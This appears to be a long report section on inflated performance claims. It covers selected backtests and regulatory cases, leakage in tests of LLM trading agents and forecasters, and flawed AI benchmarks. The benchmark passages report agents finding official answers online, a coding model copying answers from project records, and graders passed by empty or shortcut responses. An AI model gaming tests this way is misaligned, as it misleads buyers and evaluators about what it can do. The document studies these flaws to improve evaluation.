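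Researchers at Quantopian, a website where anyone could write and backtest trading strategies, compared the backtests of 888 strategies with their performance on at least six months of later data (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, 2016). The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for strategies that had been backtested more often, as expected if users kept the versions with the best backtests.

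The later results covered only six months, so luck also affected them, and even a perfect measure of skill would have predicted them poorly. But luck only partly explains the failure. A machine-learning model that used many features of each backtest, such as its volatility and largest fall from a peak, explained 17% of the variation among strategies outside its training data. The backtests contained some useful information, but very little of it was in the figure that sellers are most likely to advertise.

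### R&W's "certified" profits

From April 1993 to March 1996, R&W Technical Services sold more than 1,000 copies of a futures trading program at about $2,500 each. The program applied preset formulas to market data each day and recommended trades for the customer to place when the market opened the next morning. R&W advertised enormous profits from seven years of trading with the system and called these results "certified". It said it was selling the program partly to raise more money for its own trading with the system.

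R&W had never placed a trade with the system. The Fifth Circuit's *R & W Technical Services Ltd. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2000) explains that the company had run the system on live data and recorded what the trades would have earned. R&W argued that these "paper" trades were reliable because the system had no hindsight. The distinction was reasonable because the designer of an ordinary backtest may already know the prices it uses.

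Judge Patrick Higginbotham replied that simulation allows an unscrupulous seller to "test an arbitrarily large number of potential investment systems at little cost" and then market the ones that did best. The seller then chooses what to sell with hindsight, even if every test used live data. A seller that had to risk real money on each test could not afford to run so many. Nobody alleged that R&W had tested many systems, but the court used the argument to explain why a reasonable buyer would care whether the trades were real.

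The court also noted that paper trades assume customers can buy at the opening price and will keep following the system after a series of losses. R&W's claim to trade with its own system mattered too, because buyers reasonably take a developer's use of its own product as a sign of confidence. R&W pointed to its refund policy, which promised the purchase price plus 10% to anyone who had not made a profit after a year. Only 11 customers seem to have asked for a refund. The court answered that a refund for the software did not excuse misrepresenting the much larger risks of trading futures.

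The Fifth Circuit upheld the finding of fraud but set aside the penalty, which an administrative judge had set at $7.125 million and the CFTC had reduced to $2.375 million. The agency had no evidence that customers had lost money, and it had refused to hear from satisfied ones after its lawyers said that the software's effectiveness was not at issue. The CFTC's own witness had made $60,000 in a year with the system. The court told the agency to recalculate the penalty, starting from R&W's net profits and reducing that figure for any evidence of customer satisfaction. R&W's false claim was therefore illegal whether or not the program worked, but customers' results could affect the penalty. However, one profitable user among more than 1,000 buyers is weak evidence that the program worked, for the same reason that ten correct letters are weak evidence.

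Using real money makes selection more expensive, as the court said, but does not prevent it. A firm could put $5,000 into each of 20 accounts, run a different strategy in each and advertise the best. This would tie up $100,000, which is what R&W charged for 40 copies of its program.

### Trades and accounts chosen afterwards

Ronald Schoemmell and Valdimar Thorkelsson ran R.S. of Houston Workshop, which charged $2,800 for a four-day course on trading futures. They published what they called the hypothetical trading record of their method. The CFTC found in May 2000 that they had created the record by looking back at the market and using their own judgement to choose trades, prices and times.

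The agency contrasted this with a genuine simulation, in which preset rules turn past prices into trades and anyone with the same data can reproduce the result. The distinction also matters for AI products, because if an employee decides afterwards which of a model's signals "count", the record partly reflects the employee's hindsight.

The two men also claimed to trade successfully themselves. Schoemmell said he traded for a living, but he had lost money in every year he traded. Thorkelsson had one profitable year between 1993 and 1999, in which he made $55. They settled without admitting or denying the findings, and each paid $10,000.

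Hedgeable, a robo-adviser with about $81 million under management, based a performance claim on a selection of real client accounts. It published a comparison in which its clients earned 4.2% a year over 2014 and 2015, while an index of two rival robo-advisers lost 0.53% a year. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018), Hedgeable's figures came from 22 accounts in 2014 and 38 in 2015, and left out 1,104 others.

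Hedgeable disclosed that it had counted only accounts that were open and invested for a full calendar year, but not that this excluded more than 96% of its accounts. The SEC concluded that the remaining clients had probably earned higher returns than average, since people with poor returns are more likely to leave. Hedgeable could have avoided much of this bias by including every account for the months it was open.

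The comparison had other faults. Hedgeable had estimated its rivals' returns from information on their websites, and it had advertised two-year totals for both sides as annual returns. The correct annual figures were 2.07% for Hedgeable and −0.27% for its rivals, which halved Hedgeable's apparent lead even before correcting for the missing accounts. The company paid an $80,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

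### Lists and warnings

Regulators have tried several safeguards against selected and simulated results:

| Rule | What it covers | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| SEC's 1961 rule, since replaced | Advisers' past picks | A list of all picks |
| CFTC's Rule 4.41 | Futures advisers' simulated results | A fixed warning |
| SEC's Marketing Rule | Advisers' hypothetical performance | A suitable audience |
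| Rule 2210, for US brokers | Projections and target returns | A ban with exceptions |
| EU investment rules | Simulated results and forecasts | Limits on the data behind them |

The list was the most direct remedy. For each pick, it had to give the date, the advice, the price at the time and a recent price, so readers could calculate the average result. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) also required a first-page warning, in type as large as the largest in the text, that future picks might not be profitable or do as well as those on the list. A complete list would have exposed the sender of the 1,024 letters, because it would have shown predictions of both a rise and a fall.

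A list of picks does not show which strategies a seller tested and discarded before publishing. The seller can also choose how to summarise the picks. AltIndex's 47.5% may cover every stock that scored at least 70 on the chosen day, but a seller in its position also chooses the minimum score, the starting date and the holding period. With three minimum scores, six dates and three periods, it could choose from 54 overlapping records. The Marketing Rule no longer requires a list, but advisers must present past advice and performance in a "fair and balanced" way. That standard could cover this kind of choice, but it is harder to check.

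Rule 4.41 requires futures advisers to put a prescribed warning on simulated results. According to the warning, the results do not represent actual trading and may not properly reflect market conditions such as a shortage of buyers or sellers, designers of simulated programs have the benefit of hindsight, and nobody is promising similar profits. The rule applies to trading advisers even if they do not have to register. In *Advertising by Commodity Pool Operators, Commodity Trading Advisors, and the Principals Thereof* (2007), the CFTC clarified that the warning must appear prominently and right beside the figures, so AVCO could not have complied by putting it on a separate page.

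Even buyers who take the warning seriously cannot use it to compare products, because a seller that tested one system must print the same words as a seller that tested 10,000.

### The SEC's limits on hypothetical performance

The Marketing Rule instead restricts who may see such results. It defines hypothetical performance as results that no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved, including backtests, model portfolios, targets and projections. Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First "Marketing Rule" Action* (2023) quotes the three conditions for using it. The adviser must have policies designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the likely finances and goals of the intended audience. It must give that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the results. It must explain the risks and limitations of relying on them.

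Under the rule, a message sent to one person is normally not an advertisement. The law firm Pickard Djinis and Pisarri (2021) explains that such a message can be an advertisement if it contains hypothetical performance, unless it goes to an investor in a private fund or answers an unsolicited request. An AI adviser that volunteers a backtest in a chat may therefore have produced an advertisement, though the same backtest would be exempt if the client had asked for it unprompted.

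The SEC also made an exception for interactive tools that clients use to run their own simulations, such as retirement calculators. The adviser must describe the tool's method and limitations, and tell clients that the results are hypothetical and may vary with each use. The adviser must also explain which investments the tool considers and whether it favours some of them.

This exception suits automated financial planning because a client cannot sensibly choose how much to save without a projection. The client enters the amount saved, but the firm usually chooses the assumed return. Someone who saves $6,000 at the end of each year for 30 years would have about $399,000 at 5% a year and $567,000 at 7%. A seller could make its plans look better by raising the assumed return, so the explanation of the method needs to be easy to find.

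### Titan's 2,700% return

The first case under the Marketing Rule concerned hypothetical performance. Titan, an investment adviser that dealt with customers through a mobile app, launched a crypto strategy on 10 August 2021. It advertised an "annualized" return of up to 2,700%.

Titan had calculated that a hypothetical account would have gained 21% in the strategy's first three weeks, and assumed that it would do so again every three weeks for a year. A year contains about 17.3 such periods, and

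1.21^17.3 ≈ 27.

An investment of $10,000 would therefore grow to about $272,000, a gain of more than 2,600%. The remaining difference from 2,700% is probably due to rounding, since a three-week gain of 21.2% would produce that figure. A three-week gain of 20% would give an annual gain of about 2,260%, so a change of one percentage point in the three-week gain changes the annual figure by more than 350 points.

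The calculation was arithmetically correct, but three weeks of results are almost no guide to the next year. Titan did not say in its advertisements that the account was hypothetical, that the record covered only three weeks, or whether the figure allowed for fees. Mayer Brown reports that readers could find some general information behind links labelled "Disclosures" and "Track Record", including a statement that the calculation used "short-term results". The SEC found this information less clear and prominent than the 2,700% figure, and insufficient to explain the risks to Titan's audience, mainly retail investors (individuals investing their own money).

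Titan agreed to pay an $850,000 penalty and $192,454 in repaid gains and interest, according to the SEC (2023). These sums also settled charges about the custody of clients' crypto assets, Titan's contracts and other matters. Titan did not admit or deny the findings.

The SEC then looked for other advisers showing hypothetical performance on public websites. In September 2023 it settled with nine firms for a combined $850,000 (Seward & Kissel, 2023). Akin Gump's *"Round 2" of Marketing Rule Enforcement Actions* (2024) describes settlements with five more the following April, for $200,000 in total. Four of the five had corrected their practices before the SEC's enforcement staff contacted them, and paid between $20,000 and $30,000 each.

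The fifth, GeaSphere, paid $100,000. It had also made misleading claims about its performance, shown returns without deducting fees and failed to keep records supporting its figures, according to the National Law Review's *The Pitfalls of Hypothetical Performance Data* (2024).

The SEC charged most of these firms with having no adequate policy for matching the results to an audience, so it did not have to show that the results themselves were misleading. The rule is therefore much easier to enforce than a ban on unfair selection, because investigators only need to look at a public web page and ask for the firm's policy. But a firm with a good policy and a suitable audience can still show the best of 1,000 backtests if its explanation satisfies the other two conditions.

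### Projections by brokers and in Europe

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees US brokers, has long been stricter than the SEC. Its Rule 2210 bans performance projections in communications with the public. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) lists three exceptions: illustrations of mathematical principles, certain investment analysis tools, and price targets in research reports.

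In October 2026 the SEC approved a fourth exception, which FINRA will apply from 1 February 2027. It will let brokers show projected or target returns under conditions very similar to the Marketing Rule's, and will require them to keep a record of each projection's source. The exception is narrower than the Marketing Rule because it does not cover every kind of hypothetical performance. FINRA says it is meant for investors with the money and expertise to evaluate a projection, and generally not for mass advertising. A broker that passes on someone else's projection need not verify every assumption, but must assess the source and check whether the available information supports the figure.

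FINRA dropped several safeguards from earlier versions of its rule on projections. One would have expressly banned projections based on backtests, according to Mayer Brown's *FINRA proposes amendments to communications rule to permit use of projections* (2026). After public comments in 2026, FINRA also removed an express requirement that projections have a reasonable basis, though its general standards for fair communications still apply.

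State securities regulators opposed the change unless it included stronger protection for retail investors. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*, their association wanted brokers to have procedures ensuring that retail investors who received projections had the expertise and resources to understand the projections' limits. It also wanted brokers to show these investors projections only when recommending a particular investment or strategy.

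EU law bars investment firms from basing a forecast on simulated past performance, a restriction that FINRA abandoned. Firms may show the simulation itself, but it must relate to a financial instrument or index and use the actual past performance of the same instrument, a substantially similar one or one that underlies it. The data must normally cover at least five years, or the instrument's whole life if that is shorter, in complete 12-month periods, so Titan's three weeks would not have been enough. Britain has kept these conditions for simulated results, and its financial regulator, the FCA (2025), also requires a prominent warning.

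These conditions work well for a new fund that tracks an old index, because the index has a real history. They are harder to apply to an AI trading program, because its backtest tests a strategy instead of an instrument. Five years of real prices also do not prevent selection, since a seller can test 1,000 strategies on the same five years. The table of Sharpe ratios shows that the best of these would score about 1.5 by luck.

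None of the five rules expressly requires sellers to state how many strategies they tested, though the Marketing Rule might implicitly require an adviser to disclose the number when explaining a backtest's limitations. A specific requirement would be easy to meet because backtesting software can count the strategies automatically. It would also give expert buyers the number they need for Bailey and López de Prado's correction. However, a seller could understate the count by discarding its early tests and starting a new log with the winning strategy.

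## Testing AI forecasters and trading agents

A backtest is weaker evidence for a language model than for a fixed formula. A formula that buys shares when they rise above their 200-day average gives the same signals on 2022 prices no matter what people wrote about 2022 afterwards. A language model may have been trained on those accounts, so it can do well in a backtest on 2022 by using memorized outcomes. Researchers call it leakage when a model's training data, or the data it can look up, contain test answers or information about later events.

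Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured such memories directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%. For periods after the model's training data ended, its guesses correlated much more weakly with the real movements, and chance could explain the correlation.

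EU law normally requires simulated results to cover at least five years. This rule makes sense for formulas, but leakage undermines it for AI models. Luna's training data run to February 2026, so a five-year backtest ending in late 2026 would include more than four years whose outcomes the model may have learned in training.

### How later information gets into a test

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found less obvious leaks in tests that ask models to "forecast" past events. One comes from the choice of questions. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher compiling a test in 2025 might include that question because her death had settled it. But a model that knew the date of the test could work out that the answer was "no" without forecasting anything, because a "yes" could not have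 been settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and 10% in another gave away their answers in this way.

Researchers also write test questions from old news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that test correctly.

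Search tools also leak later information, because their date filters are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to pages from January to September 2024 and found one, supposedly from January, that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can give hints about later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

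A seller could test only on events after the model's stated training cutoff, but that date is only approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When told that its cutoff was November, the model named the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a possible visit. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that a model's knowledge can also end months before the stated date. Testing only on events after the model's release is safer, provided the developer does not later add news to the model's instructions.

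Paleka and colleagues concede that they have not proved that these flaws inflated any published score. They argue that nobody can rule it out, which is a serious problem for a seller that must substantiate its claims.

Wrongly dated news can also make a fixed trading rule look more profitable than it is. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares for a day after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date. But many headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the rule was trading on news that had not yet been published. With the correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% per trade.

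### Trading agents in longer and later tests

The developers of FinMem and FinAgent, two trading agents built on language models, tested them for six months on five or six assets. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) repeated some of these tests. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023, but in the repeat it gained 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with a smaller model. Both results were still far better than holding Tesla, which lost 20%.

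The advantage mostly disappeared in a longer test covering 2004 to 2024. The researchers drew shares from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later left the stock market. With randomly chosen shares, both agents earned less than an investor who bought and held the same shares. FinAgent earned more than buying and holding when it traded shares that had recently done well, but its average Sharpe ratio was 0.10, against 0.38 for holding the shares. Leakage cannot explain the agents' poor results, since any memory of the period should have helped them.

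In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of memory. They ran five agents on Nasdaq-100 shares in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and the other in late 2024, after GPT-4o's training cutoff. The market gained between 13% and 14% in each period, but the agents' total returns were between 50% and 72% lower in the second. Leakage probably contributed, because GPT-4o and two other models also scored above 85% on average when asked to recall past prices and market events. But the study compared only one pair of six-month periods, so luck could explain much of the drop.

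The paper also claims that agents' returns fall to "a statistical zero" after the cutoff, but its own later results contradict this. Between July 2024 and June 2025, three of the agents it tested beat buying and holding on all six assets. These results are not good evidence of skill, though, because the test covered only one year and a few well-known assets such as Tesla, Nvidia and Bitcoin. The researchers were also testing their own new system, which came first on every asset, so they had some of the same incentives as a seller.

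Wang tested newer models more carefully, having six of them manage simulated portfolios of large US shares in 91 runs. The models made decisions every five trading days and saw each headline only after it was published. In the runs summarised below, Wang also hid company names and dates to make it harder for the models to rely on memory. The benchmark for these runs is SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

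| Test | Period | AI agents' return | Simple benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Kim and colleagues, random shares | 2004–2024 | −0.1% and 4.5% a year | Holding the shares: 6.7% a year |
| Li, Kim and colleagues, recent winners | 2004–2024 | 3.6% and 14.0% a year | Holding the shares: 9.9% a year |
| Wang, crash and rebound | 2020 | 0.9% to 25.4% | SPY: 17.2% |
| Wang, falling market | 2022 | −8.4% to 1.4% | SPY: −18.6% |
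| Wang, rising market | January–November 2026 | −0.6% to 8.1% | SPY: 12.1% |

A seller could present the 2022 results as evidence of skill, since every model beat the market by at least ten percentage points. But the agents kept about half of their money in cash, which limited their losses in 2022 and their gains in 2026. Wang therefore calculated each run's alpha, the return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investing styles would have earned. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. A single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance, so the average across all runs, −2.3% a year, is more informative.

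These were small and mid-size models with plain instructions, so stronger models or agents with better data might do better. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar result from another benchmark, StockBench, where most agents failed to beat buying and holding between March and July 2025.

Wang's experiment also showed two problems for buyers. First, two models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines from their instructions. A seller could truthfully advertise that such an agent reads the news, even though reading it didn't measurably improve returns. Second, two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A seller can therefore backtest the same language model repeatedly and keep the best result, whereas a formula gives the same backtest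 until the seller changes it.

### Live trading contests

Live contests prevent leakage because the outcomes do not exist yet. In the first season of Alpha Arena, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade crypto assets. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as finding out whether a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max won with $12,231 and DeepSeek finished with $10,489. The other four each lost more than 40%.

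The season lasted just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. A trader would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 8.4 over two weeks to pass Benhamou and colleagues' test for luck, and the test does not adjust for picking the best of six contestants. The next season began in November 2025 with $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). The news site Aigazine reports that Grok 4.20 won with a two-week gain of 12.11%. Shortly after that season ended, the account of the previous winner, Qwen3 Max, held $5,953.

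A contest this short can reveal reckless trading, since a model that loses 60% in two weeks is taking risks that few savers would accept, but it cannot show which model has skill. Longer contests would help, but organisers cannot repeat one for a model that comes out later. For example, *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested models live for 50 days, and a model released the next year cannot trade live on those days.

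### Scoring forecasts

Profit is a poor measure for a tool that forecasts elections or court rulings. Researchers usually score such tools with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

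A Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If each event has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 5% every time will score about 0.0475 without being able to tell which events are likelier. A seller could therefore advertise a score below 0.05 by choosing easy questions. Buyers can compare two scores only if the forecasters answered the same questions or someone has adjusted the scores for difficulty.

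### How many predictions are enough

Many sellers advertise something simpler, the percentage of their calls that were right. Suppose a seller claims to be right 55% of the time about whether a share will rise. To distinguish this from coin-tossing, a buyer needs about

[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 780 calls.

The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of judging a seller who is only guessing to be better or worse than chance. The 0.84 gives a seller whose true accuracy is 55% an 80% chance of passing. The 0.05 is that seller's edge over the 50% expected from guessing. A seller who is right 60% of the time needs about 190 calls to have the same chance of passing, but one who is right 55% of the time and makes one call a week needs 15 years.

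Making more calls each week helps less than it seems, because the calls tend to be right or wrong together. If a seller predicts that 20 technology shares will rise and the whole sector falls, most of the 20 calls will fail for the same reason. For m calls a week, with a correlation of r between whether one call is right and whether another is, the number of equivalent independent calls is

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

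With a correlation of 0.2, 20 calls count as about four independent ones, and 2,000 calls count as about five. Even a product that rates 2,000 shares, like AltIndex, would need three years of weekly predictions to accumulate the equivalent of 780 independent calls. Predictions of which shares will beat the market should be less correlated, because a general rise or fall no longer determines all the results. At a correlation of 0.02, 2,000 calls count as about 49, and 16 weeks would be enough. For three-month predictions like Danelfin's, 16 separate periods would still take four years.

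Forecasts about politics have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster who treated one result as certain had a good chance of coming first on a set of such questions and a similar chance of doing terribly. The winner of a single forecasting contest may therefore have won by making a large bet that happened to be right.

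### AI forecasters against expert humans

ForecastBench, a public leaderboard run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids most of the information leaks in backtests by using only questions that have no known answer when the forecaster submits a prediction (*ForecastBench*, 2024). It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments.

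The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July of that year, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* no longer found a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems, the best of which came from the company Cassi AI. This result does not show that the systems and superforecasters are equally good, and the institute acknowledged that its human forecasts dated from 2024.

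Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so competes with these systems, argues in *Not So Fast* that the comparison measured improving AI systems against a "frozen human baseline". Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still did in April. An advertisement based on the March ranking would have been out of date within weeks.

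Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a crowd forecast. A system can do well on these questions by copying the price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were given. None beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Paleka and colleagues had suggested measuring how much a system improves on the crowd, which a buyer who wants to bet against a market also needs to know.

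Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems and its professional forecasters answer the same new questions, so neither side relies on old results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places, which matters to a buyer who is paying for one bot rather than ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville works with one of the companies competing.

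*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The results support the claim that the best systems equal top humans, but showing a clear lead would require a new round of human forecasts. This is consistent with the poor record of trading agents, because a share price already reflects the views of many experts, and a system that matches one expert can still fail to beat the market.

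In July 2026, the AI company Lightning Rod (2026) said that its small model Foresight-V4 performed "alongside human superforecasters". The claim is plausible given what other systems had achieved by then. But the company said it had submitted the model for upcoming ForecastBench rounds, so it made the claim before those rounds could test it. Systems appear on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so the company could have had much better evidence after a short wait.

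Other sellers point to profits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believed him. Kalshi's trading records could confirm the gain, but they would not show whether the founder had also started other accounts with $35 and lost it all.

### What a sound test requires

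A sound test needs a prospective record, meaning predictions or trades that the seller logs with a third party before anyone knows the outcomes. The record has to include every prediction or trade, scored by a rule the seller fixed beforehand.

Danelfin's three-month probabilities could be tested with a public record. The company could log each share's probability every day, along with the model version. Before starting, it would have to name the index it compares shares against and say how it would score a share if another company buys the firm. Three months later, anyone could calculate the Brier score and compare it with the score for giving every share the same probability.

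A rule that requires sellers to count every result should cover all accounts, model versions and repeated runs, and every prediction within each. Otherwise a seller could keep 20 logs and publish the best. The rule should also require the test's end date to be set in advance, so that the seller can't stop counting while it is ahead. For a trading agent, the rule should specify which costs to deduct and a benchmark with similar exposure to the market, so that an agent doesn't appear skilled just because it held cash when the market fell.

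Financial regulation mainly distinguishes trades made with real money from trades made without it. Under the Marketing Rule, a portfolio that traded on paper at live prices is hypothetical performance, just like a backtest. The Fifth Circuit was not impressed by R&W's paper trades, partly because sellers can run so many of them. A complete log of trades or forecasts, recorded before the outcomes are known, would meet that objection. It would also prevent leakage, since real-money trading prevents leakage only because it happens live. A rule for AI forecasters should therefore treat such a log as much stronger evidence than a backtest, even if no money changed hands.

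## Benchmarks and product tests as evidence for sales claims

Many sellers of AI agents advertise benchmark scores, because most agents do not trade or forecast and so have no returns or Brier scores to advertise. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks used to score AI systems, and buyers treat the score much like an investment record.

A score of 80% literally means that one version of an agent, with particular instructions and tools, passed 80% of a particular set of tasks. A buyer who sees "80% on a leading coding test" in an advertisement may conclude that the agent can do about 80% of a programmer's work. Under the FTC's test for deception, the seller is also responsible for that implied claim if reasonable buyers would infer it. The score supports the implied claim only if the agent had no access to the answers, the grading was correct, the seller did not select the score from many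 results, and the tasks resemble the buyer's own.

### Leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of coding agents after its release in 2024. It consists of 500 bug reports and similar requests from 12 open-source software projects. The agent receives a request and the code from before programmers resolved it, and automatic tests check the agent's solution. The programmers' own solutions are public, so AI companies may have trained their models on them.

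OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task description did not mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes.

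OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. The FTC considers what experts in a field would accept as evidence, so a seller that relied on this benchmark score alone in late 2026 would have a weak case.

Agents can also find answers during a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 test runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. In eight cases on one benchmark, agents found the official answers online. The researchers also had to discard a customer-service agent's results because its instructions contained examples from the test, a problem they noticed only after paying for the runs.

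*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model whose developer claimed it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' records. Counting those answers as wrong would lower its score to about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

### Flawed grading

The benchmark τ-bench includes simulated customer service for an airline. Some customers ask for something the airline does not allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a program that returned an empty response to every customer. It passed 38% of the tasks because doing nothing left the bookings as they should be, compared with 35% for an agent built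 on GPT-4o.

Researchers checked ten widely used benchmarks for agents. In seven, the grading could pass wrong results or fail correct ones. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill, or could fail despite having it. Grading errors raised scores by 31 percentage points on a test of writing code for graphics chips, but by about 5% on a test of using websites. Buyers therefore cannot correct for bad grading by deducting a standard amount from every score.

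In 2026 Wang and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks with an automated tool and found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, the tool got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. A dishonest seller could do the same, but the audit does not show how much of any published score came from such shortcuts. The researchers repaired four of the benchmarks so that shortcuts worked on fewer than 10% of the tasks.

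Bad grading can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions for differing from the original solution in unimportant details. The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

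If that estimate is right, an agent that passed every sound task and no others would have scored about 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. The improvement was still large. Even if the best model passed all the broken tasks, it must have passed about 72% of the sound ones, while the best model eight months earlier could have passed at most a third of them.

### Choosing among private versions

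Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates models by having visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the organisers let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best rating. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers have an interest in the outcome because they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

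Researchers measured how much luck affects ratings by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Each copy's rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The highest rating among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high on average, according to Bailey and López de Prado's formula for the best result among many worthless strategies.

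Meta's versions presumably differed, and choosing the best version of a product is a normal part of development. The seller can remove the effect of luck by using one set of votes to choose a version and a fresh set to produce the rating it advertises. Singh and colleagues instead want the leaderboard to publish every rating permanently, much as the SEC's 1961 rule required a list of all past picks. They also warn that the version on the leaderboard may differ from the one customers can use.

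### Test tasks and the buyer's own work

A coding agent can pass a sound test and still produce work that an employer would reject. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The four reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each solution.

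The maintainers also reviewed human-written solutions that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this inconsistency by dividing each agent's approval rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI solutions that had passed the automatic tests would still have been rejected. The agents' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written.

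This is close to comparing a benchmark with a workplace, but the maintainers' decisions were hypothetical. The agents also could not revise their work after criticism, though a programmer normally could. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point figure may not apply to current agents.

Real projects now accept substantial work done with AI. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into its public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. AI models estimated that, on a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These results describe people working with agents, so they do not support a claim that an agent works alone.

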